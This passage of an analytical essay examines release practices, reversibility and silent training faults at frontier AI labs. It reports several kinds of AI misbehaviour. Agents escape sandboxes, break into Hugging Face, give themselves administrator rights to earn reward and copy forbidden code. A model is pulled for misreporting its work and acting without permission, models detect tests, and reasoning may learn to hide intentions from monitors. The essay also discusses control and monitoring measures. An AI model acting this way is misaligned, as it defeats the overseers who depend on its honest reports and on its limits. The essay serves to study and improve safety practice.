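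| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Reasoning cleared every turn | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Limit on answer length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

OpenAI's repairs took minutes or hours, while Anthropic's took days or weeks, even though reverting a setting is much easier than rescuing an overloaded cluster. Finding out that something was wrong took most of the time.

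A customer did some of the monitoring. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, who works at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's report does not confirm all of her claims. Before that report came out, Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, had attributed recent changes mainly to product choices, according to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*. His explanation was right about the reasoning default but left out the bug that made Claude forget. Techzine also quotes a researcher who doubted the benchmark comparisons that other users had cited.

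Mowshowitz, in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #8*, called the faults "the flip side of moving so quickly" and thought Anthropic had been too aggressive if it had three such incidents within a month. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the exact public version and to run broad tests for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. For any change that might trade away quality, it also promised gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a change runs for a time before it goes further. Soak periods and gradual rollouts are standard SRE practice. Anthropic was still adding them in April 2026, which suggests it had treated changes to instructions and settings as too minor to release in stages, as CrowdStrike had with its configuration updates.

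Sometimes nobody finds a clear cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that OpenAI's Codex team had investigated complaints about its coding agent and found no single large fault. The team blamed several smaller faults and gradual changes in behaviour, some encouraged by new features. John Zachary Fitch, a software developer, says the investigation missed a fault that OpenAI had shipped on 1 October 2025, and that he reported it on 8 January 2026. By his account, this was another silent failure, which produced no obvious error message and appeared only in the public version.

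### Where the analogy stops

Better SRE would have made some of these failures smaller, which is a reason to use more of it. Other problems come from the nature of models, and standard SRE practices do less to address them.

Model quality has no error signal as clear as a crash rate. Suppose a change raises the share of requests that crash from 0.1% to 3%. In 300 requests, engineers would expect nine crashes instead of fewer than one, and they would catch the problem almost at once with a canary release. Suppose instead that the change lowers the share of coding tasks a model solves from 60% to 57%. If engineers run 300 independent tasks on each version, chance alone typically moves the difference by about four percentage points, which is more than the drop itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% threshold, they would need about 4,200 tasks per version. Running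 the same tasks on both versions can reduce that number, but someone still has to decide what counts as solved. For advice or conversation there may be no agreed answer, and users' approval can mislead, as it did before the GPT-4o rollback.

Behaviour may also change after a canary, but the 3/n rule assumes that later requests will resemble the canary's. The bug that cleared Claude's reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a 30-minute canary could not have triggered it however many requests it handled. Failures can also depend on scale or later changes, as OpenAI's large clusters and Anthropic's traffic change showed. If someone posts a way round a model's safeguards online, the failure rate can rise from almost zero to a much higher level without any change to the model. Unlike ordinary server software, a model may also behave differently when it detects that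 it is being tested.

An error budget also makes no sense when the first failure is unacceptable. Every bad minute counts the same, and each new period brings a new allowance. That works for a chatbot that is briefly offline, but not for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or an agent that breaks into a hospital's network. Testing can't make up for this, because showing with 95% confidence that such a failure happens less than once in a billion requests would take three billion requests without one. An agent could also escape from a sandbox without using any of the budget, since ChatGPT could be available throughout. For bugs in training, monitoring the live service starts too late, because the fault is already part of the model.

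Google's engineers distinguish their own services from safety-critical systems, where the tolerance for risk is usually part of the basic definition of the product. For most Google services, engineers have to work out the tolerance with the people responsible for the product. A defender of SRE can therefore reply that nobody meant it to be the only safeguard, just as nobody expects a hospital's reliability targets for its computers to replace the rules for surgery.

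The reply is fair, and SRE still has many uses at an AI company. Some of the sandbox escapes of 2026 began with ordinary mistakes in network settings. Staged changes, checks on live systems and practised rollbacks make such mistakes rarer and quicker to fix. They are less effective against an agent that is searching for a security hole. Safety cases and the other practices for graver risks are also less developed than SRE, which makes the reply less reassuring.

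The most useful idea AI companies can take from error budgets may be to decide in advance what will make them stop. Anthropic's feature freeze of spring 2026 worked somewhat like this, although the company chose when to freeze and was not forced to by an exhausted budget. For the most serious failures, a company could set the budget at zero, so that a single sandbox escape, for example, would halt that kind of work. A zero budget never refills, so the company could not restart just by waiting for the next quarter. Someone would have to argue convincingly that the same kind of failure could not happen again, and someone else would need the authority to reject that argument.

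## Which mistakes can be undone after release

A company that tolerates no failures of certain kinds first has to decide which kinds those are. In his 2015 letter to shareholders, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos suggested sorting decisions by whether they can be reversed. He called irreversible decisions one-way doors and wanted managers to make them slowly, after wide consultation. He considered most decisions two-way doors, which can be reversed. In a passage that Farnam Street's *Unconventional and Determined* (2024) reprints, he says "high judgment individuals or small groups" should make these quickly.

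Bezos was mainly worried about slowness. NOBL's *How Jeff Bezos Frames Decisions for Speed and Inventiveness* quotes his warning that large organisations slip into "one-size-fits-all" decision making. He covered the opposite mistake in a footnote, saying that companies that habitually use the quick method for irreversible decisions go extinct before they get large. At least one popular version lost the distinction between reversible and irreversible decisions. Gupta (2017), who drew career advice from Bezos's letters for Fortune, put the idea under the heading "Any decision can be undone".

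### What waiting is worth

Economists have worked out the value of keeping options open. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, considers wild land that a developer could build on now or later. Nobody can restore the land once it is built on, and people may later learn that it was worth more untouched. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

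Suppose a dam would bring 60 units of benefit but flood a valley. Left alone, the valley is equally likely to be worth 100 units or nothing, and a survey next year will show which. Its average value is 50, so an official who goes by averages builds the dam now. If she waited, she could preserve the valley if it proved to be worth 100 and build the dam if it proved worthless, for an average of 80 units. Waiting is therefore worth up to 20 units. Henry argued that people who replace an uncertain future with its average choose the irreversible option too often. Without a survey, though, the official would learn nothing by waiting and would only postpone the dam's benefits.

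Releasing a model involves the same trade-off. Suppose a four-week delay costs 4 units in lost sales and in benefits that users go without. The model has a 2% chance of a serious fault, and four more weeks of testing would find half of such faults in time to fix them. The delay then prevents the loss in 1% of cases, so it pays only if

0.02 × 0.5 × L > 4,

where L is the harm that would remain after the company had repaired the fault. L therefore has to exceed 400 units. A company should ship despite a possible 20-unit bug, because waiting saves 0.2 units on average and costs 4. It should not ship if the fault would cost 10,000 units, because waiting saves 100. The two faults are equally likely, so a company that looks only at probabilities will treat them alike. At 10,000 units, even testing that finds one fault in fifty is enough to break even, so weak tests are a poor excuse for skipping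 them.

If only real use can reveal the fault, testing finds nothing, so the 0.5 becomes zero and waiting has no benefit, however large the loss. This is the best argument for early release, and some evidence supports it. OpenAI's tests missed the persistence of the model that published its work on GitHub, and staff discovered it only by using the model. But a company can get real use without releasing to everyone. Suppose it gives the model to 1% of users for the same four weeks, and this trial reveals nine faults in ten. For the 10,000-unit fault, the average costs, including the cost of delay, are as follows.

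| How the harm arises | Release to everyone now | Four weeks of testing in-house | Four weeks with 1% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| It grows with the number of users | 200 | 104 | about 26 |
| A single user is enough to cause all of it | 200 | 104 | about 204 |

The trial is easily the best choice for the first kind of harm but slightly the worst for the second, because it finds the fault only by letting the disaster happen. (The second row assumes that the 1% includes a user who would trigger the disaster.) The case for early release is therefore strong when harm builds up user by user and weak when a single event does all the damage.

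Delaying a release can also help even if it uncovers no faults. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers do, and is not set by a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. On that view, a company can spend four weeks making a fault less likely or less harmful, for instance by training the model to respect restrictions or by building a better way to stop it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but thinks that even the practices Anthropic holds up as an example are "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. If he is right, a few more weeks of the same work won't reduce the risk much.

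### Sorting AI decisions

OpenAI considers irreversibility when deciding which dangerous capabilities to track. Since April 2025, it has tracked a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable", according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The abilities of models to act alone over long periods, copy themselves or undermine their own safeguards don't yet meet all five criteria, so OpenAI studies them as research categories instead. Some failures involving these abilities could be among the hardest to reverse.

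The decisions that AI companies make vary a lot in how much the company can take back.

| Decision | What the company can take back | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Updating a chatbot | The update, in about a day | What people did or came to believe while it was live |
| Selling access to a model over the internet | Access, for one customer or for all | Answers that customers have kept |
| Publishing a model's weights | Only its own download page | Every copy that others have made |
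| Losing weights to a thief | Nothing, though it can close the hole | The stolen copy |
| Letting out dangerous knowledge | The answer or page that contained it | What readers have learned |
| Running a training stage | The model, by returning to a saved copy | What the model did outside the sandbox, and what others built from its output |
| Giving an agent outside access | The access, within seconds or minutes | Messages it sent, data it copied, systems it damaged |

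A company that sells access to a model through an API keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can watch for misuse, ban accounts, tighten the safeguards or switch the model off. It loses these powers when it publishes the weights. Anyone with a copy can train the model further, including to remove its refusals, and the company can't fix copies it doesn't control.

Releasing weights to a limited group first hardly helps, because the restriction lasts only as long as every recipient keeps the file private. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and within about a week someone posted the weights online. OpenAI avoided this problem with GPT-2 by publishing smaller models first. Testing before publication is also limited, because it covers only the model as it is at the time, and outsiders can keep adding tools and training for years.

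An irreversible release can still be harmless. The full GPT-2 can't be withdrawn, but there is no need to withdraw it. What matters is how much harm the public weights add beyond what people could already do with downloadable models, and that harm shrinks as better free models appear. Permanence can also be useful. When Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese open model, no company could have switched the model off partway through. But the most capable model in the world has no free equivalent, and its developer couldn't undo a mistaken decision to release it.

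Thieves can publish a model's weights, or at least pass them to a rival state, even if the developer never releases the model. Anthropic (2026) quotes a report by the research organisation RAND that calls protection against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Not releasing a dangerous model makes it less likely that the weights get out, but from the day the developer trains the model, it still risks a leak that can't be undone.

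Dangerous knowledge varies more in how far its release can be undone. During tests, OpenAI's Astra found two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI is reporting to the software's maintainers. Once users install the fix, knowing about a flaw is of little use. The closest equivalent for a new pathogen is a vaccine, which takes far longer to reach everyone.

Deleting a bad model can leave its influence in several others, because developers also use models to generate data for other models and to grade them. A training run can therefore be less safe than it looks in the table, where Anthropic threw away three days of work and lost nothing else. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI recommends that developers be able to identify every time a misaligned model was used in these ways, so that they can remove the effects. Tracking these uses as they happen takes little effort,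 but reconstructing them afterwards is probably very hard.

With agents, how much a company can undo depends on how soon it acts. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's "Control Room" can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, but a person or program must first give that command. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* described OpenAI's monitoring in August 2026 as designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and an agent can do a lot in that time.

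### How small steps add up

A company can make a long series of reversible decisions and still end up in a position it can't reverse. One reason is that people come to depend on the product. Suppose each release adds 10 units to the harm that withdrawing a chatbot would do, because more customers have built their work around it. A fault that does 55 units of harm justifies withdrawal after the fifth release, when withdrawing would do 50, but not after the sixth, when it would do 60.

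OpenAI could technically have rolled back the more mildly flattering version of GPT-4o as easily as it did the April 2025 update, but doing so would also have removed improvements in other skills.

Competitors' reactions can also make a release's effects hard to undo. OpenAI could have shut ChatGPT down in December 2022, but its competitors would still have known how many people wanted a chatbot. If each company releases a little sooner because the last one did, no company can restore the slower pace by withdrawing its own release, because it doesn't control the others.

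Using each model to build the next may be the hardest practice to reverse, because a team that relies on a model for research will be reluctant to set it aside. Amodei wants a law to slow this down. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his proposal, under which developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next ones, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. A fixed wait makes it easier to go back, because nothing depends on the new model during that time. But if a model's faults take months to show, 14 days may reveal few of them.

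### Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra shows how a developer can handle a release that is only partly reversible. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI had concluded this the night before. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI paused internal work on the model until it met stricter security controls.

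OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI suspected the answers had leaked into Astra's training data, so it made a new version of the test from 20 recent serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. Astra did far better on the new version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests led by experts, Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

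OpenAI then sorted Astra's uses by how much harm they could do. Most customers would get the model with its safeguards on, while a small group of testers would get the advanced cybersecurity functions first, followed by defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. This makes sense if mistakes in cybersecurity use are harder to undo. OpenAI can correct a bad answer about a spreadsheet in the next update, but an attacker can keep a working exploit after OpenAI has closed the account.

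The arrangement depends on the safeguards working for everyone else. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt were independent, someone who made 20 would still have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses other safeguards, including programs that screen requests and stricter limits on accounts it considers risky. Each failed attempt also gives the company a chance to notice. Still, when one success is enough to cause harm, the chance of stopping every attempt matters more than the refusal rate.

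OpenAI also tested whether Astra would break out of a task by itself. It planted decoy targets around the hardest problems from the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra also never tried to get round an automated reviewer that had rejected one of its actions. These results are less reassuring because, as Rodriguez reported, outside testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test.

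The weeks of delay probably did some good, since OpenAI used them to strengthen the model's safeguards and its own research systems. But OpenAI, which had a product waiting for release, also judged when they were strong enough.

OpenAI decided differently about the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and scrapped its release. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to reuse the underlying base model for further reinforcement learning. Withholding a model is usually reversible, because the company can change its mind later and has lost mainly time. Mowshowitz pointed out that GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers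 already had a new model, and Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The decision shows that OpenAI will hold back a defective product, but it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would hold back an excellent one.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was stricter. It set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and listed the safeguards the company would need at each. Anthropic called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, which many people understood as a promise to pause. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

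The promise had always been weaker than it looked, because a footnote contained an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The first version let Anthropic loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. By 2026 a rival might well have met that condition.

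One of Anthropic's reasons for the change was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, though it had expected to be able to. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished, so Anthropic learned very little by waiting. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold, since admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

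Competition was the main reason Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a claim in the company's policy that if one developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

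This argument can be put into the formula too. Let m be the share of the loss that one company's caution would actually prevent. Delay then pays only if

0.02 × 0.5 × m × L > 4.

If rivals would release a similar model anyway and m is 0.1, the loss has to exceed 4,000 units instead of 400. This is a serious point for misuse by customers, because a criminal Anthropic turns away can go to another company.

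It is much weaker for accidents. If Anthropic's agent breaks out of Anthropic's sandbox, or a thief takes Anthropic's weights, no competitor was going to cause that loss, and m is close to 1. Yet security against theft is one of the areas where Anthropic promises less in version 3.0. Protection against hackers working for states, which Anthropic had planned to require at a later threshold, is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. The company keeps its existing protections and has done more than the policy requires. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it is replacing outside software with its own and moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects.

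Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw the change as a broken promise, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted a board member who said the new approach was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected to change his mind later, and a company close to building a profitable and dangerous model will be under the same kind of pressure to change its mind.

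Williams and Freund were critical at first, then more positive. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest policy to one that Anthropic would have used a footnote to escape. The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some internal models and explaining why the company went ahead. Williams and Freund remained concerned that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They also pointed out that a pause would have been a more credible signal of danger than a report is likely to be. This seems right, because governments would pay more attention to a company that stopped selling its best model than to a document.

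Anthropic has still delayed some models since dropping its pledge. In November 2026 it put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But according to Diario TI, he calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments, so outsiders can't count on them when a delay would hurt the company more.

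### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI has moved towards a formal test before some decisions, while Anthropic has partly moved away from one. Under its old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that the risks were acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy raises the threshold and only recommends that the industry produce a "strong argument". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed arguments of this kind for company rules and government regulation, and discussed what still had to happen before they could substantially inform decisions.

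OpenAI's September 2026 proposal calls for such documentation before a developer continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. This early timing makes sense once agents in training can affect the outside world, because deleting a model doesn't undo what it did there.

According to IT之家, OpenAI wants several senior managers, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, to review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm within a set time, the run should stop automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should keep records of agents' actions that nobody, including the agents, can alter, and should stop work if a model recognises tests more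 often than a set limit.

Individual vetoes would catch more bad arguments if the reviewers judged independently. If three independent reviewers each had an even chance of spotting a bad argument, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time. But OpenAI's reviewers won't be independent, because they read the same document, work for the same company and want the same model released. OpenAI's guidelines would be stronger if an outsider held one of the vetoes.

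The proposal also covers less than its name suggests, because it applies to reinforcement learning but not to internal or external deployment, which OpenAI reviews separately. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead* reports a post in which Altman said that OpenAI now writes safety cases before frontier runs "we expect to significantly increase capability". A run with an unexpected gain in capability would fall outside that description, and such surprises are a large part of what worries developers. Altman also said that by "pacing" the company does not mean "stopping".

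Perhaps the more useful change is to make training itself easier to undo. By 18 November, OpenAI had concluded that frontier training should have no live internet access, and it had teams of its strongest models attack the barriers to see whether they hold. If they do, a bad run has no effects outside the training environment, and the company can undo it by deleting the model. Isolation can therefore sometimes make an irreversible mistake reversible, but it also makes training less realistic.

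At the end of November, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman went further and proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grew. This is close to what Arrow and Fisher would advise, because raising a limit later is easy, but getting rid of a system that has slipped out of control may be impossible.

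The limits are hard to measure. OpenAI favours combining other tests with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Amodei, whose essay came out a few hours earlier, wants regulators to be able to block both training and release, though he gives no figures for his thresholds either.

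## Whether errors in training can be caught in time

A company can undo a bad training run by deleting the model, as long as the model has been kept isolated and somebody notices that the run was bad. Fixing a model after launch also depends on somebody noticing the problem, and people notice problems less often in machine learning than in ordinary software.

An ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote down. If a billing program misplaces a decimal point, a customer complains, and an engineer can check the bill against the price list. Engineers use machine learning when nobody can write the rules, so they have no list of correct weights to check a trained network against.

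Networks can also learn despite faults in their training, which makes those faults hard to notice. Suppose a bug scrambles the labels on 2% of the examples from which a network learns to recognise spam. The network still learns the pattern from the other 98%, and its prediction error falls as usual, but it ends up slightly worse than it would have been with correct labels. An engineer could find the bug in minutes by testing the labelling code by itself, but would have almost no reason to suspect it from looking only at the finished network.

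### How the debt builds up

Technical debt is programmers' term for the extra work that shortcuts cause later. Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, argued that machine learning systems have all the usual technical debt plus kinds specific to machine learning, and that hidden debt "compounds silently". They wrote from experience at Google, and several of the problems they described have since turned up in frontier models.

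A trained model mixes its inputs together, so changing one can alter how the model uses all the others. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement. If one input has been slightly wrong for a year, the model has adjusted to the error, and a team that quietly fixes the input may make the predictions worse. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 seems to have gone wrong in a similar way, when the company combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

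Engineers often save a model's output in a log or shared file, where other teams build on it without telling the model's owners. Sculley and colleagues call these teams' systems undeclared consumers. The owners can break one without knowing it exists when they improve the model. Deadlines encourage undeclared use, because people in a hurry use whatever signal is most convenient.

Much of the remaining trouble comes from parts that do no learning. Glue code, which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages, can make up 95% or more of a mature system. Every system also has settings that choose its data and control its training. These settings can outnumber the lines of code, yet engineers tend to treat them as an afterthought and may not test them, which creates configuration debt. Anthropic and OpenAI have each traced a serious training fault to a wrong setting.

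Sculley and colleagues warned that a team's speed proves little about the state of its code, because the full effects of technical debt appear only later. A company that ships often and smoothly may still have a training system full of errors. Sometimes the effects are obvious, as when the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Those losses were easy to see, but an error in a training run may produce no comparable warning.

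### Graders that read the reasoning

The best-documented silent fault at frontier developers concerns the chain of thought, which they try to keep away from graders so that models don't learn to hide their reasoning. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety document published with the model, clarifying that it still did not train on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, on the next model, Opus 4.6, similarly stated that the company did not train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way.

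Two months later, in a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read the model's reasoning in about 8% of RL episodes, an episode being one attempt at a training task. The error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The February assurance was therefore mistaken, though its writers presumably didn't know that. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The reward code was in effect an undeclared consumer, reading text that engineers had meant for other purposes without causing a crash.

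Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts this as at least the second independent accident of this kind at the company. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood praised Anthropic for reporting the errors and speculated that they happened because many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking that every environment kept the reasoning hidden.

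OpenAI found its own version of the fault only after training, when it scanned past runs with a system it had built to detect such errors automatically. According to Redwood Research, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The arithmetic for a canary release applies here too, so the rarer the error, the more samples someone would have had to read to find it.

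| Error | Share exposed | Chance that 100 random samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 8% | over 99.9% | 36 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | about 200 |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6, the earlier error | under 0.01% | under 1% | at least 30,000 |

These figures apply only if the person reading the samples knows what to look for. Someone checking only for broken tasks could read an exposed sample and approve it. For larger numbers of samples, Redwood Research suggests an automatic test that alters only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the score changes.

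Redwood guesses that someone could have noticed the larger error in the two earlier models within a few hours, and that a process to catch most such environments before training would have taken a couple of weeks of one person's time. These are an outsider's estimates, made with hindsight. But if they are even roughly right, the error, though silent, would have taken little work to find, and a company with the resources to train the model certainly had the resources to check for it.

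### Why a patch may not be enough

An engineer can correct the reward code fairly easily, but the correction helps only the next run. Training has already spread the effects of the error through billions of weights, and nobody can remove them. Developers can go back to a copy saved before the error began, as Anthropic once did with Mythos Preview, but this gets expensive when the error has lasted through the training of three models.

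A company could instead keep the model and show that the error did little harm, as OpenAI tried to do. Its researchers found that access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grader's scores. A monitorability score, which measures how well a reader can tell from a model's reasoning what the model is doing, also stayed fairly constant through the affected training. The researchers repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on the score, but they did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

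Redwood Research's reviewer thought this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models. The rest came from a scenario that OpenAI's tests could have missed. Suppose the model's reasoning mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks down only those. They would make up 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (Redwood's text has 150 in a million, apparently by mistake.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the desire without otherwise changing its reasoning, and the monitorability score would stay the same.

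Redwood guesses that this frontier training run might have produced ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At fifteen in a million, 150 million of those tokens would have come from those attempts. OpenAI's staff thought the scenario unlikely but could not share why. Redwood put only about a 3% chance on the training having taught these models to leave out such warning signs.

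If training on a model's reasoning taught it to leave things out, the damage would be very hard to repair by ordinary means. Developers would look for the damage in the reasoning, which wouldn't show what the model had left out. They could reward the model for reasoning more candidly, but that would mean training on the reasoning again.

The damage could also reach later models that learn from an earlier model's output. In a footnote to the February report, Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 had learned early in its training from transcripts of earlier models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

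None of this proves that the accidents did much harm. Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but Redwood guesses that this is mainly for other reasons. One is that the models sometimes reason in the answer itself, which training does score. Anthropic's safety claims relied little on reading the reasoning, so Redwood did not take the errors as typical of how careful the company is.

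Whatever the cause, the reasoning seems to be getting less useful to monitors. In an open letter of October 2026, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that "the monitorability of frontier models is degrading". They had a grievance, since OpenAI had fired them the week before, but they also quoted its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who described the trend as negative. Korbak had investigated why monitorability had dropped in models of Astra's generation, so OpenAI had noticed the drop before it knew the cause.

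### Tasks that nobody could do

Some training errors give a model practice at breaking rules. In May 2026, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that required files from the internet, but the agent's environment had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible, according to its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in. The agent spent a long time looking for another way to get the files.

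Other developers make the same mistake. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes one task that needed a database nobody had set up and another that required proving a theorem the model judged false. In both, the model began to wonder whether it was being tested, and that suspicion can change how it behaves.

An impossible task is harmful in training because RL reinforces attempts that score well, even if they are rare. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a task with no legitimate solution. In 990 it gives up honestly and scores nothing, and in ten it gets around the restrictions and scores full marks. Training strengthens whatever the ten attempts had in common, so a fault that an engineer might regard as a nuisance teaches the model to get around restrictions.

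OpenAI found real cases in which training rewarded agents for getting around the limits of a task. In one, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site's controls didn't let it set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights over the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Another agent was supposed to rebuild a software library without seeing the original, but it found a flaw that let it copy the original and was also rewarded.

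OpenAI reports that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible for most of the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company says that it tries to fix faulty tasks, but that unstable infrastructure, subtle misconfigurations and the scale of training make it difficult to ensure that every problem has a legitimate solution. It identified the increase in probing in retrospect, by reviewing the models' reasoning. By then, fixing the tasks could not repair the model, and OpenAI stopped all work on it and on the models derived from it.

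Flawed tests can mislead developers about a finished model as well. The cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model has solved 198 of them in OpenAI's evaluations. Some may be impossible, as the benchmark's creators had warned. The unsolved tasks are 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on an improvised message board before the break-in. Tasks that would only lower a weaker model's score seem to have led a persistent one to look for forbidden ways to succeed.

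In 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark with 500 problems. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which can raise their scores. Because these errors push scores in opposite directions, a model's total score could look plausible even if many of the individual results were wrong.

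### The code itself

Outsiders know little about the code in which such faults hide. French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI* is one of the few detailed accounts. In mid-2025 OpenAI kept most of its code in one large repository, written mainly in Python. The repository held both libraries by engineers with ten years at Google and throwaway notebooks by new PhDs. The company did not enforce a common style guide. The team doing the work usually decided how to do it, and French-Owen saw about half a dozen libraries for jobs such as managing queues or running agents. The main version of the code failed its automated checks more often than one might expect.

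*Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2025) cites research that found duplicated code contributed significantly to technical debt in machine learning, particularly in configuration and model code. If six teams have written their own version of the same function, an engineer who fixes a fault in one may not know about the other five.

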